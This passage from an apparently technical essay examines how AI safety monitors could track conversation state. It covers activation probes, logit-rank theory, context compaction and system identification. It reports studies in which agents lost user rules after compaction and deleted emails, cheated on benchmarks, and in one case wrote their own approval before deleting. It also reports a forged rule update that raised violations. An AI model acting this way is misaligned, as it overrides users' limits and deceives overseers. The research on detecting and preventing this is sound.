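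*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports better figures for linear probes that track how activations change from turn to turn. On 450 harmless conversations and 450 that split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and 90% at best, across six models. Harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful and the probe classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would raise about 111 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

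In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built what they call a stateful probe, which scores each token using earlier activations as well as current ones. A stateless probe uses only the current ones. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 trainable parameters that updates a fixed-size record at every token. They trained it on more than a million stretches of text from sessions in which the model Beam-501B-A23B or another model acted as an agent. A language model had labeled each stretch as harmful or harmless in light of what came before it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. In replayed attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from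 8.27% to 0.56%, if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the reply counts as blocked.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to the short record that the homework service needs. But the record isn't a state by itself, because updating it requires new activations, which the model computes from the whole context. If the software deleted the context and kept only the probe's record, neither the model nor the probe could continue correctly. The training labels also describe the current stretch of text, not what will happen several turns later. Two conversations with the same record could therefore develop very differently after the same next message, and Alfano and colleagues don't report a same-state test that would reveal this.

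## Whether a few numbers can predict a model's replies

Probes look for a small summary inside the network, but one can also build a state from the outputs alone, as the Hankel matrix did for the deletion rule. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) applies this approach to language models and reports that a large table of a model's logits is close to a table of low rank, so a few hundred numbers per history can partly predict what the model will write. This approximation works on average, but safety control depends on rare replies.

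### A table of logits

The table has one row for every history h. Each column stands for a pair, made up of a future f (a stretch of text that follows the history) and a token z that might come next. The entry is the mean-centered logit

L(z | hf) = log P(z | hf) − (1/V) Σ_v log P(v | hf),

where hf is the history followed by the future, P is the model's next-token probability, and the sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes a normalizing term that isn't linear and would spoil the algebra below. If the columns include every future up to some length, a row contains all the information needed to sample a continuation of that length. The rank of this table is the model's logit rank.

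As in a Hankel matrix, each entry in the table depends only on the joined text, so one can derive an update rule from the table. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) describes the classical method, which splits the Hankel matrix into two thin factors, drops the parts with little weight, and derives one linear update matrix for each pair of action and observation.

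The main difference is that the new table contains logarithms of probabilities. Suppose a program prints 20 random bits and then repeats them. In a table of probabilities, the row for each 20-bit history has a 1 under the future that repeats it and a 0 under every other 20-bit future. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is 2^20, or about a million. But Golowich and colleagues prove that 21 numbers can reproduce the program as closely as one likes if they determine logits. Twenty of the numbers store one bit each, and the other always equals 1.

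Real text resembles this program. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a December follow-up by the same researchers, points out that the likely continuations of different histories barely overlap. The rows for different histories in a probability table therefore have almost nothing in common, so the table's rank can't be low.

### More than the output layer's limit

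The output layer alone guarantees a low rank when the only future in the table is the empty one. It multiplies the final vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3.5-9B, by a fixed matrix to get the logits for the whole vocabulary, so the rank can't exceed 4,096, however many histories there are. Natural text may fit this limit well. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a rank of 2,560 was enough to match a sample of real next-token distributions much more closely than trained models did, although this may not hold for larger samples.

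The limit doesn't apply to longer futures. Suppose a model's final vector is a single number c, and its two tokens have the logits c and −c. With only the empty future, the rank is at most 1. Now suppose c is 1 when the future repeats the history and 0 otherwise. For ten-bit histories and futures, the values of c form a 1,024-by-1,024 table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This table has rank 1,024, even though the output layer receives only one number. Golowich and colleagues make a similar argument for any length of text. The output layer doesn't guarantee a low rank across longer futures, so a low rank there is an empirical finding about trained models.

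### What trained models show

The researchers tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which isn't a transformer. They took most of their text from Wikipedia and some from scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. They cut histories of 50 to 200 characters from some passages and futures of up to 150 characters from others, then joined every history to every future.

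The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a table would have 10 trillion entries, which is too many to store. The researchers therefore kept only the 50 tokens per future that the model rated most likely after that future alone. This left about 5 billion entries.

One way to judge the rank of such a table is to write it as a sum of patterns, each of which is a list of row weights multiplied by a list of column weights. Singular values measure the sizes of these patterns, from the largest down, and keeping the first r patterns gives the closest table of rank r. In the experiments the i-th singular value was roughly

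σ_i ≈ C · i^(−α),

with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most tables. The value 0.5 is a threshold because the squared error from dropping patterns is the sum of their squared singular values. If α is above 0.5, this sum stays finite, and some fixed rank achieves any given relative error for a table of any size. If α is below 0.5, the required rank grows in proportion to the table.

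An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, and the fixed rank can be enormous. If the power law held exactly for every singular value, 500 patterns would miss 24% of the squared size of a table with 10,000 rows and 61% of that of an infinite table. Missing only 1% of the infinite table would take more than 10^27 patterns. The real proportions will differ, since the researchers left the largest singular value out of their fit. They also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, which is worrying when it is already so close to the threshold. These tables have no exact cut-off like that of the deletion rule, which had a rank of 3.

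The second measure compares predictions. For each history and future, let p be the model's distribution over the 50 tokens and q the distribution from the low-rank table. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ_z p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)),

is zero if the two agree and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that p makes likely. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of histories and futures for ranks from 5 to 500. The average fell roughly as a power of the rank, and the curve hardly changed when they shrank the table by factors of up to 16. This stability is the best evidence that the pattern continues in tables too large to compute.

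The low rank comes from training. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374. At that exponent, even an approximation whose rank is a sixteenth of the number of rows misses half of the table's squared size. The average divergence from a low-rank table dropped sharply early in pretraining, then rose slowly. Later training may add detail that doesn't fit into a few numbers, but Golowich and colleagues do not establish what caused the rise.

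Two further checks suggest that the numbers describe the histories themselves. When the researchers turned the futures into nonsense by shuffling all tokens among them, many of the weighted-sum relations between histories still held. The relations also carried over from one trained model to another.

One experiment expressed each of 50 new Wikipedia passages as a weighted sum of 40,000 other histories and used the weights to predict the next 15 tokens. This worked better than giving the model only the last five tokens. Weights fitted only to the next token predicted that token well but later tokens much worse, the same way the single bit failed in the deletion example.

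### A state that each token updates

If the logit rank is exactly d, the table leads to a state model. Golowich and colleagues prove that the model then behaves exactly like an input-switched affine network, a design that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its state x is a list of d numbers, and at each step

z_t is a random draw from softmax(B_t x_{t−1})
x_t = A_{z_t, t} x_{t−1},

where softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The matrix B_t converts the state into logits, and the token z_t selects the matrix A that updates the state. The matrices may also depend on the position t. A version with the same matrices at every position exists too, but for texts of T tokens it may need T times as many numbers. Conversely, every network of this kind with d numbers has a rank of at most d between histories of any one length and their futures.

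The proof builds the matrices from the table. For each history length, it picks d histories so that the row of every other history of that length is a weighted sum of their rows. The weights for the current history are its state. Appending a new token to each of the d histories gives rows that are weighted sums of the d rows picked for the next length, and those weights fill the matrix A.

Here is a network with two numbers and the tokens "yes" and "no":

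A_yes = [0.5 1; 0 1], A_no = [0.5 0; 0 1], B = [1 0; −1 0].

The state is (s, 1). Each token halves s, and a "yes" token then adds 1. The logits are s for "yes" and −s for "no", so the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−2s)). The state starts at (0, 1), which gives "yes" a probability of 50%. After "yes" the state is (1, 1) and the probability is 88%. If "no" comes next, the state is (0.5, 1) and the probability is 73%. The table lists the logit of "yes" for these three histories.

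| History | No future | Future "yes" | Future "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| yes no | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The third row is the average of the first two. This is not true of the probabilities, since the average of 50% and 88% is 69%, not 73%. Adding more histories and futures leaves the rank at 2, because every entry is still a weighted sum of s and 1.

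An input-switched affine network meets both conditions for a state, and its state is short enough for the homework service. But a chat model that can recall details on demand must have a high exact logit rank. Suppose a user marks each of 1,000 files "keep" or "delete", and the assistant can later say correctly whether any given file may be deleted. If each yes-or-no answer depends on the sign of a weighted sum of d numbers, those numbers can produce every combination of answers to at most d questions. The logit rank is therefore at least 1,000. A state with 500 numbers would give the wrong answer about some file for some list, however well it predicted ordinary text.

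### Learning from queries and from transcripts

Even when a tiny state exists, it may be impractical to find. Golowich and colleagues show this with noisy parity, a standard hard problem in cryptography. A program has a secret set of positions between 1 and 100. It prints 100 random bits, then one more bit to indicate whether the number of 1s at the secret positions is odd. This last bit is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knows the positions only needs to track whether the count so far is odd or even, which the network can do with two numbers.

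Someone who has only transcripts must find the secret set among 2^100 possibilities. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can learn every model of low logit rank from samples, even when the rank is 2. Ordinary conversations may be far easier to learn than this worst case, but a low rank alone doesn't guarantee that the homework service could learn the state from its logs.

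The puzzle becomes easy if the learner can choose the text and read the logits. She first reads the probability that the last bit is 1 after 100 zeros. She then changes one zero to a 1 and reads it again. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90%, that position is in the secret set. Testing each position this way gives her the whole set after 101 queries.

Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that learns any model of exact logit rank d from such logit queries. The learned model is on average within ε of the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size V, the text length T and 1/ε.

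Many operators can't query logits because their provider returns only sampled text. They could estimate the logits by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but Golowich and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits in the worst case. The researchers leave open whether an efficient method exists that needs only samples from chosen prompts.

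Their follow-up paper extends the theorem to models whose rank is only approximately low. It measures the average absolute error in the logits over histories and futures that the model generates, except for a random token at the end of each. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens, this error was roughly proportional to d^(−0.1) for ranks d from 5 to 500. At that rate, going from 5 numbers to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving the error requires about 1,000 times as many numbers.

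The theorem needs a far smaller error. It requires less than about d^(−9.5), which is 2 × 10^−26 for d = 500. The number of queries it allows for is also impractical, at roughly

T^13 · d^4 · V^4 / ε^4.

For texts of 20 tokens, with d = 500, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, the method needs at most about 5 × 10^51 queries, though it may need far fewer in practice. A simplified version learned a rank-4,000 model from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and produced readable sentences. The theorem shows only that efficient learning is possible if the error in the low-rank fit is small enough.

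The learned model also fails the update condition. If the algorithm only updated the weights at each token, they could grow by a factor of about d each time. To prevent this, it recalculates the weights for all earlier positions whenever it draws a new token, which requires the full text. The service therefore still has to keep the whole transcript instead of replacing it with a short record.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) attempts to turn a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton and has a similar problem. It first rewrites attention as two running totals, but both depend on the newest token, so each new token requires recomputing them from the entire history. It then factors a Hankel matrix with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, strings of up to two tokens already make 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal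 and colleagues haven't run the method on a real transformer.

### Average error and rare harm

Suppose that after one pair of history and future, the model begins a harmful answer with a probability of 1%, but the low-rank table puts it at 0.01%. The estimate is too low by a factor of 100, but the KL divergence for this pair is only 0.036. If one pair in 1,000 has such an error, the average KL divergence rises by less than 0.00004. The average would still look excellent, so the service would have no warning of these errors.

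A low-rank fit keeps the patterns with the largest singular values, so it is also likely to drop rare patterns first. In a table with 10,000 histories and 500,000 columns, a pattern that moves every entry up or down by 0.1 has a singular value of about 7,000. A pattern that raises 20 columns by 5 in only ten of the histories has a singular value of about 70, so the fit would drop it long before the first. Yet adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by almost 150, which could be the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer.

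The choice of tokens adds to this problem. The main experiments keep the 50 tokens most likely after the future alone, so a reply that becomes likely only because of something in the history may be missing from the table. The researchers also tried 50 random tokens per future and found a similar decay, but each token had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included.

The rank also depends on which histories the researchers sample. Golowich and colleagues matched each history in their Wikipedia table with the one whose row was closest, and most pairs shared a subject, as one would expect if subject matter accounts for most of the variation. For example, a passage about an airfield in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian air force base. Two homework chats that differ only in a remark at turn 8 would probably have similar rows in such a table, even if the remark should change the answer about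 the medicine. Researchers couldn't use a table without such chats to find out how many numbers it takes to tell them apart. Both papers test short passages rather than conversations with turns.

A learning guarantee in total variation distance doesn't solve this. If the allowed error ε is 0.01 and one student in 1,000 mentions distress, the learned model could be completely wrong about all those chats and still satisfy the guarantee. The algorithm for exact rank has the same limit, because some of the rank may come from sequences so rare that no efficient search would find them.

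Rare futures can affect predictions about common ones. Suppose two candidate rows give a pair of tokens the logits (40, 0) and (40, 20). The second token's probability is about 4 × 10^−18 under the first row and 2 × 10^−9 under the second, so a million samples would almost certainly not distinguish them. If the prediction for another history uses this row with a weight of 1/40, the logits become (1, 0) or (1, 0.5), and the second token's probability is 27% or 38%, a difference of 11 percentage points. The December paper adds new futures to the table whenever a check on fresh text finds a mismatch, but a check can find mismatches only in the text it samples.

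Golowich and colleagues mention safety methods based on control theory as future work. The homework service could start by building a table whose rows are its own chats, including matched pairs that differ in one early remark, and whose columns are follow-up questions that might lead to harm. Each entry would be the log-odds of an unsafe answer. The table's rank would be the number of coordinates a linear safety state needs for those chats and questions, and it could be much smaller than the rank for all text. The service would have to judge any approximation by its largest error.

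## A written summary as the state

Software for long tasks already replaces conversations with short records, written as text rather than numbers. When the context window fills up, the software has a model write a summary, removes the old text, and lets the model continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and an agent (a model that software runs in a loop with tools) may go through it dozens of times in one task. If the homework service compacted its chats after turn 10, the remark from turn 8 would affect the answer at turn 12 only if the summary included it.

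### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the compaction procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and finds that most popular agents work in a similar way. The software starts compaction when the number of tokens in the context passes a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the window. Compaction may also start much earlier, because models reason less well over long inputs. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

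The software then sends the model the conversation with a request for a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked the model for what the agent had done, which files it was changing and what came next, along with "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The software then opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some designs keep more, such as the one in *RECAP* (2026), which also retains the original task prompt and the agent's latest step.

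When the context fills again, the model summarizes text that already begins with a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, prompts the model to condense the previous summary again along with the new turns. A detail therefore stays in the summary only if every round keeps it. Agents often keep the full transcript on disk, but rereading it each time is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do this for every query.

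The same history can also produce different summaries. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize identical text ten times. The average similarity between summaries, on a scale where 1 means the same content, was 0.65 to 0.83 for inputs of 4,000 tokens and 0.47 to 0.62 for inputs of 96,000. Summaries of longer inputs were also proportionally shorter, falling from 48% of the original length at 2,000 tokens to about 3% at 96,000. Because the history alone doesn't determine the summary, an operator that wants to know the model's state has to save the summary the model actually wrote.

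### The model's state and the state of its obligations

After compaction, the model's context contains the summary and whatever else the software kept. By the earlier argument about token histories, this context is the model's state, even if every detail in the summary is wrong. The discarded text can affect the model's replies only if the agent reads it again from a file.

Whether the model is keeping the user's rules can still depend on text left out of the summary, just as it can depend on text that drops out of a full window. Suppose the deletion assistant's summary contains only "deletion is allowed". Like the single bit in the earlier example, this fits both a session with no rule and a session with one unused confirmation. The model is equally likely to take any given action in either session, but if it now deletes two files, it breaks a rule only in the second. The summary therefore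 passes the same-state test if the tester compares the model's replies, but not if the tester compares rule breaches.

Let c be the context after compaction, q the class of the discarded history under the deletion rule, and w a possible sequence of actions by the model. With the user's messages held fixed,

P(breach | history) = Σ_w P(w | c) · b(q, w),

where b(q, w) is 1 if w includes a deletion that breaks the rule in a session of class q, and 0 otherwise. The first factor depends only on the summary, and the second depends on what really happened. If the model deletes two files with a probability of 80% after this summary, the chance of a breach is zero when there was no rule and at least 80% when there was one unused confirmation. The pair (c, q) is a state for predicting breaches, but c alone is not.

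The summary could include q, which would take very little space. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a game in which one player sees the history and writes a message of limited length. A second player then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The researchers prove that the shortest message that keeps the error below a chosen level is as long as the shortest message in the corresponding one-way communication problem, a standard type of problem in computer science. If the answers must always be right, its length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes of histories that the questions can distinguish, rounded up. If the questions cover every possible future, these are the Nerode classes. The deletion rule's three classes need two bits. Separate "keep" or "delete" marks for 1,000 files need 1,000 bits, which about 60 tokens can hold.

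Since summaries usually run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, rules rarely disappear for lack of room. Tirmazi and colleagues found that real summaries can be far from the best possible ones. They put a list of 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service, along with a statement that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were barely better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure that records set membership, made far fewer errors in the same space.

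### How often rules disappear

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, started from a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review 460 emails and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the context into a summary once, at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

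For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules that limit how a model does its work, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each rule at the start of 50 long histories from ordinary chats, work with tools, and research tasks, which gave 750 cases per condition. They then checked whether the summary still contained the rule. One of the two summary prompts has a section for constraints. The table shows how often the summary kept the rule.

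| What produced the shorter context | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints section | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints section | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

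The GPT-5.4-mini tests used longer histories of about 220,000 tokens and only 300 cases each.

The 17% average survival rate for rules that Salle and colleagues cite is the plain average of 24 results, from eight ways of shortening the text and three kinds of history. Two of the eight used no summary and kept almost nothing. The four that used open models to write summaries averaged 9%, and the two that used GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. So 17% describes this mix of methods and is not a general survival rate.

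How many rules a summary keeps also depends on where they appear and how long the history is. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Some summarizers kept about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Summarizers also lost rules that the researchers hadn't inserted. Of 126 constraints people wrote in software bug reports and feature requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

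Wang and colleagues measured obedience by giving gpt-oss-120b a follow-up question with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule. Without any rule, the model chose the permitted answer 46 to 51% of the time. With the rule in the full history, it did so 59 to 71% of the time. After the open models or the two simpler methods compacted the history, the rate was 48 to 61%. Adding the rule after the summary raised the rate above 93%.

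Compaction is only part of the problem, because the model often ignored a rule that was still in its context but tens of thousands of tokens back. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that models stop following prohibitions in this way but keep following instructions to do something. An agent may keep writing the log entries its operator asked for after it has stopped obeying "never forward this data", so the operator sees nothing wrong.

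Tests with shorter histories separate the effect of compaction from the effect of length. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, some routine work and then a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. The models never broke the rule when it was in the full context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

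Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 violated company-specific rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of such rules by 50 percentage points. Models tend to follow general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, without being told, and compaction raised violations of those norms by only 6 points.

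These summaries were deliberately limited to 15 words. When Chen raised the limit to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. An operator who allows longer summaries should expect fewer losses per round of compaction, but the losses accumulate over repeated rounds. In another test, violations rose from zero before any compaction to 78% after four rounds.

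### Why task scores miss the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long, realistic tasks. In PaperBench, agents reproduce machine-learning papers; in ProgramBench, they rebuild a program that they can run, without having its source code; and in PostTrainBench, they train a small language model. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to show much. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest.

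The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold. The researchers also compared five methods: ordinary summaries, clearing old tool results, saving the full history to a file, removing old reasoning before summarizing, and having a smaller model write the summary. None of the other four beat ordinary summaries, and the last two lowered some models' PaperBench scores by up to 20 points. With two runs per task and setting, the researchers could have missed small effects.

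The summaries preserved the rules much less well than the scores. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires them to write an original version. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software's instructions explicitly called for constraints each time. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51.

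Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of these constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review between steps), and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch. With a second judge model, the measured total loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the contrast between these categories remained.

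The 81% differs from the 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues partly because the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were requirements for what to build, which Wang and colleagues mostly left out. The sessions also used different models, and users could give instructions at any time, not only at the start of a 100,000-token history. For an operator worried about prohibitions, the losses of more than a third are more relevant than the overall 81%.

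Scores can stay flat after compaction because they measure the product. The agent can reread its files to work out what it has built and what is missing, but those files don't record that it must not use the internet. Forgetting this rule may even improve the score, since downloading the original source code is easier than rewriting it.

The agent tested by Chittepu and colleagues received the task instruction again with every prompt, separately from its learned record. Its high success rate similarly doesn't show that the record would preserve a rule that appeared only in the history. *SuffiCE* (2026) trains models to write summaries that suit the agent's next steps. One of its measures takes the phrases from the old text that later actions reuse and calculates the share that the summary keeps. Training raised this share to 85.8% for three-token phrases. But an agent that obeys "never email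 anyone outside the company" may never repeat any of those words in its actions, so a summary could omit the rule and still score well.

But agents don't necessarily break a rule when the summary drops it. Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction in ProgramBench runs where the agent had not yet broken a rule. Agents broke the rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, the agent violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, and 26 of 137 preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of its cheating before its first compaction, so lost rules can't explain that cheating.

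When Salle and colleagues gave every run that broke a rule a score of zero, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary score stayed flat. Compaction may not be the cause, because runs with more compactions are also longer and offer more chances to cheat. Chen's experiment with edited summaries showed that losing a rule can cause violations, but nobody has established how often this happens in ordinary work.

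Task success is weak evidence for safety even without these complications, because an agent may finish hundreds of tasks without encountering one in which a forgotten rule matters. A test of whether a summary is a safety state needs to include such situations.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking the summarizer to keep the rules helps, but most are still lost. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, the share that survived in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one open model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. Putting rules where the summarizer can't remove them is more reliable. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. This works for rules that an operator knows in advance, but users often state theirs partway through a conversation.

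Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rules to a separate list, which the software attached to the context after compaction. The list contained over 90% of the rules in all three kinds of history, and the model chose the permitted answer 93 to 96% of the time. Rules about actions, which are often the most important for safety, were the least likely to reach the list, at 88%.

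Chen's version stores each rule word for word and reinserts it after every compaction. It took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero after ordinary compaction. The models still completed 99% of permitted requests, so it didn't make them overcautious. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), a fixed program also checks that the labeled rules are still there after compaction, and the software raises an alarm if they don't all fit.

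A list of rules can still fail in several ways. It can include only rules that a person or model can quote, so it leaves out unstated expectations. If the list is ordinary text in the context, the model may also act on a false message that cancels a rule. In one of Chen's tests, a forged update raised violations from zero to 17%, and marking the rules as the operator's own lowered this only to 10%. The model may also break a rule that has just been repeated. In the inbox experiment, repeating "don't act until I tell you to" right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email.

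In the deletion example, a list containing "ask before each deletion" distinguishes a session with the rule from one without it, but doesn't record whether a confirmation is unused. Wang and colleagues instruct their extractor to ignore one-off instructions, and "yes, delete that one" is a one-off instruction. The extractor also takes constraints only from the user's messages, so it doesn't record the deletion that uses up the confirmation. To track the obligation, the software has to update a record after both the user's confirmations and the agent's actions. A short program could do this for the deletion rule using the table of three classes. Chittepu and colleagues already use such programs for their records, and an operator can read the program to see what it stores.

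Another approach is to test the summary before relying on it. In the system built by Chen and colleagues, the agent continues from the full context while a model writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans behind the agent's next few steps, and the software repairs the summary if any are missing. This raised success by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The check resembles a same-state test that compares the full history with its summary, but it covers only one future, which averaged 2.1 steps on web research and 3.7 on coding. Most errors that changed the agent's behavior appeared within three steps, but a rule about deletions might not matter for another 300. If the agent spends the next three steps reading files, the check doesn't test whether the summary kept that rule.

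The operator could choose better continuations for testing the summary. Before discarding the old context, the software would have to give the agent the same test request, such as "clear out this folder", once with the full history and once with the summary. The test would run in an environment where no real files are at risk. If the agent asks for confirmation with the full history but deletes the files with the summary, the summary has lost something that matters. This catches only the losses that someone thought to test for.

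Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and put its location in the summary, so nothing was lost. No model did better with this method, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured only task scores for this method, so it might still help models follow rules. But a model is unlikely to search an old log for a rule that its summary doesn't mention.

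The log is more useful to the operator's own software, which can replay the events, check whether the user has an unused confirmation, and block the deletion if not, whatever the summary contains. The homework service can keep a log just as easily, but it has no table that specifies how a remark about not sleeping should change the answer to a question four or seven turns later. It would have to learn that from conversations.

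## What a limited number of conversations can determine

The homework service would have to learn a model whose state nobody has seen. Its logs contain what users and the assistant wrote, and judges can label each reply as safe or unsafe. Whether even unlimited data of this kind would determine the model is the question of identifiability. Let P_θ(log) be the probability that a candidate model θ gives to a log. The model is identifiable if

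P_θ(log) = P_θ′(log) for every log the service could collect

implies that θ and θ′ differ only in their coordinates. The service can fail in two ways. Several different models may fit its logs equally well, however many it collects, or the logs may single out the right model only after more conversations than it will ever have.

### The same behavior in different coordinates

The theory is most complete for linear systems. A conversation isn't linear, but a linear toy model shows what data can and can't settle. Let u(t) be 1 if the user's message at turn t shows distress and 0 otherwise, and let y(t) be a risk score. Two hidden numbers, x, connect them:

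x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t) = C x(t),

with A = [0.8 0; 0 0.2], B = [1; 1] and C = [1 1].

*Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (Sun and Wang, 2025) uses these matrices in a simulation. The link to distress is only an illustration. One distressed message adds 2 to the risk score on the next turn, then 1, 0.68 and 0.52 on the following three turns. This effect is the sum of two parts, one that shrinks by 20% per turn and one that shrinks by 80%.

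Now replace x with z = Px, where P is any invertible matrix. The new state follows z(t+1) = PAP⁻¹ z(t) + PB u(t), and the output is y(t) = CP⁻¹ z(t). P and its inverse cancel, so the outputs are the same as before. One such change gives

A′ = [0 −0.16; 1 1], B′ = [1; 0], C′ = [2 1],

which also produces 2, 1, 0.68 and 0.52. Right after the distressed message, the state is (1, 1) in the old coordinates and (1, 0) in the new ones. Suppose the software stops the chat when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. It would stop at once in the old coordinates and one turn later in the new ones, although the two models agree about everything observable. As Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, point out, this ambiguity remains even if the data contain no noise.

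The responses 2, 1, 0.68 and so on, which control engineers call Markov parameters, stay the same when the coordinates change. The Hankel matrix built from them and its rank also stay the same, so the number of coordinates has a fixed meaning. The system's poles, which are the eigenvalues of A, don't change either. In this example, A and A′ both have eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, the factors by which the traces shrink each turn. The values of individual coordinates and the distances between states do change. A service that refits its model every month may get different coordinates each time, so it should set its limits on predictions, such as the probability of an unsafe answer to a question about medicine.

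### From responses to a state model

The standard way to get from data to matrices like these is the Ho-Kalman procedure, named after B. L. Ho and Kalman. The service first estimates the responses by regressing the output on recent inputs. It then arranges them in a Hankel matrix:

H = [2 1 0.68; 1 0.68 0.52].

Dropping the last column leaves the block [2 1; 1 0.68], which has rank 2, so the state needs two numbers. Noise makes nearly every estimated block full rank, so with real data the procedure replaces the block with the closest matrix of a chosen rank n. It then factors the result as OQ. The first row of O is C, and the first column of Q is B.

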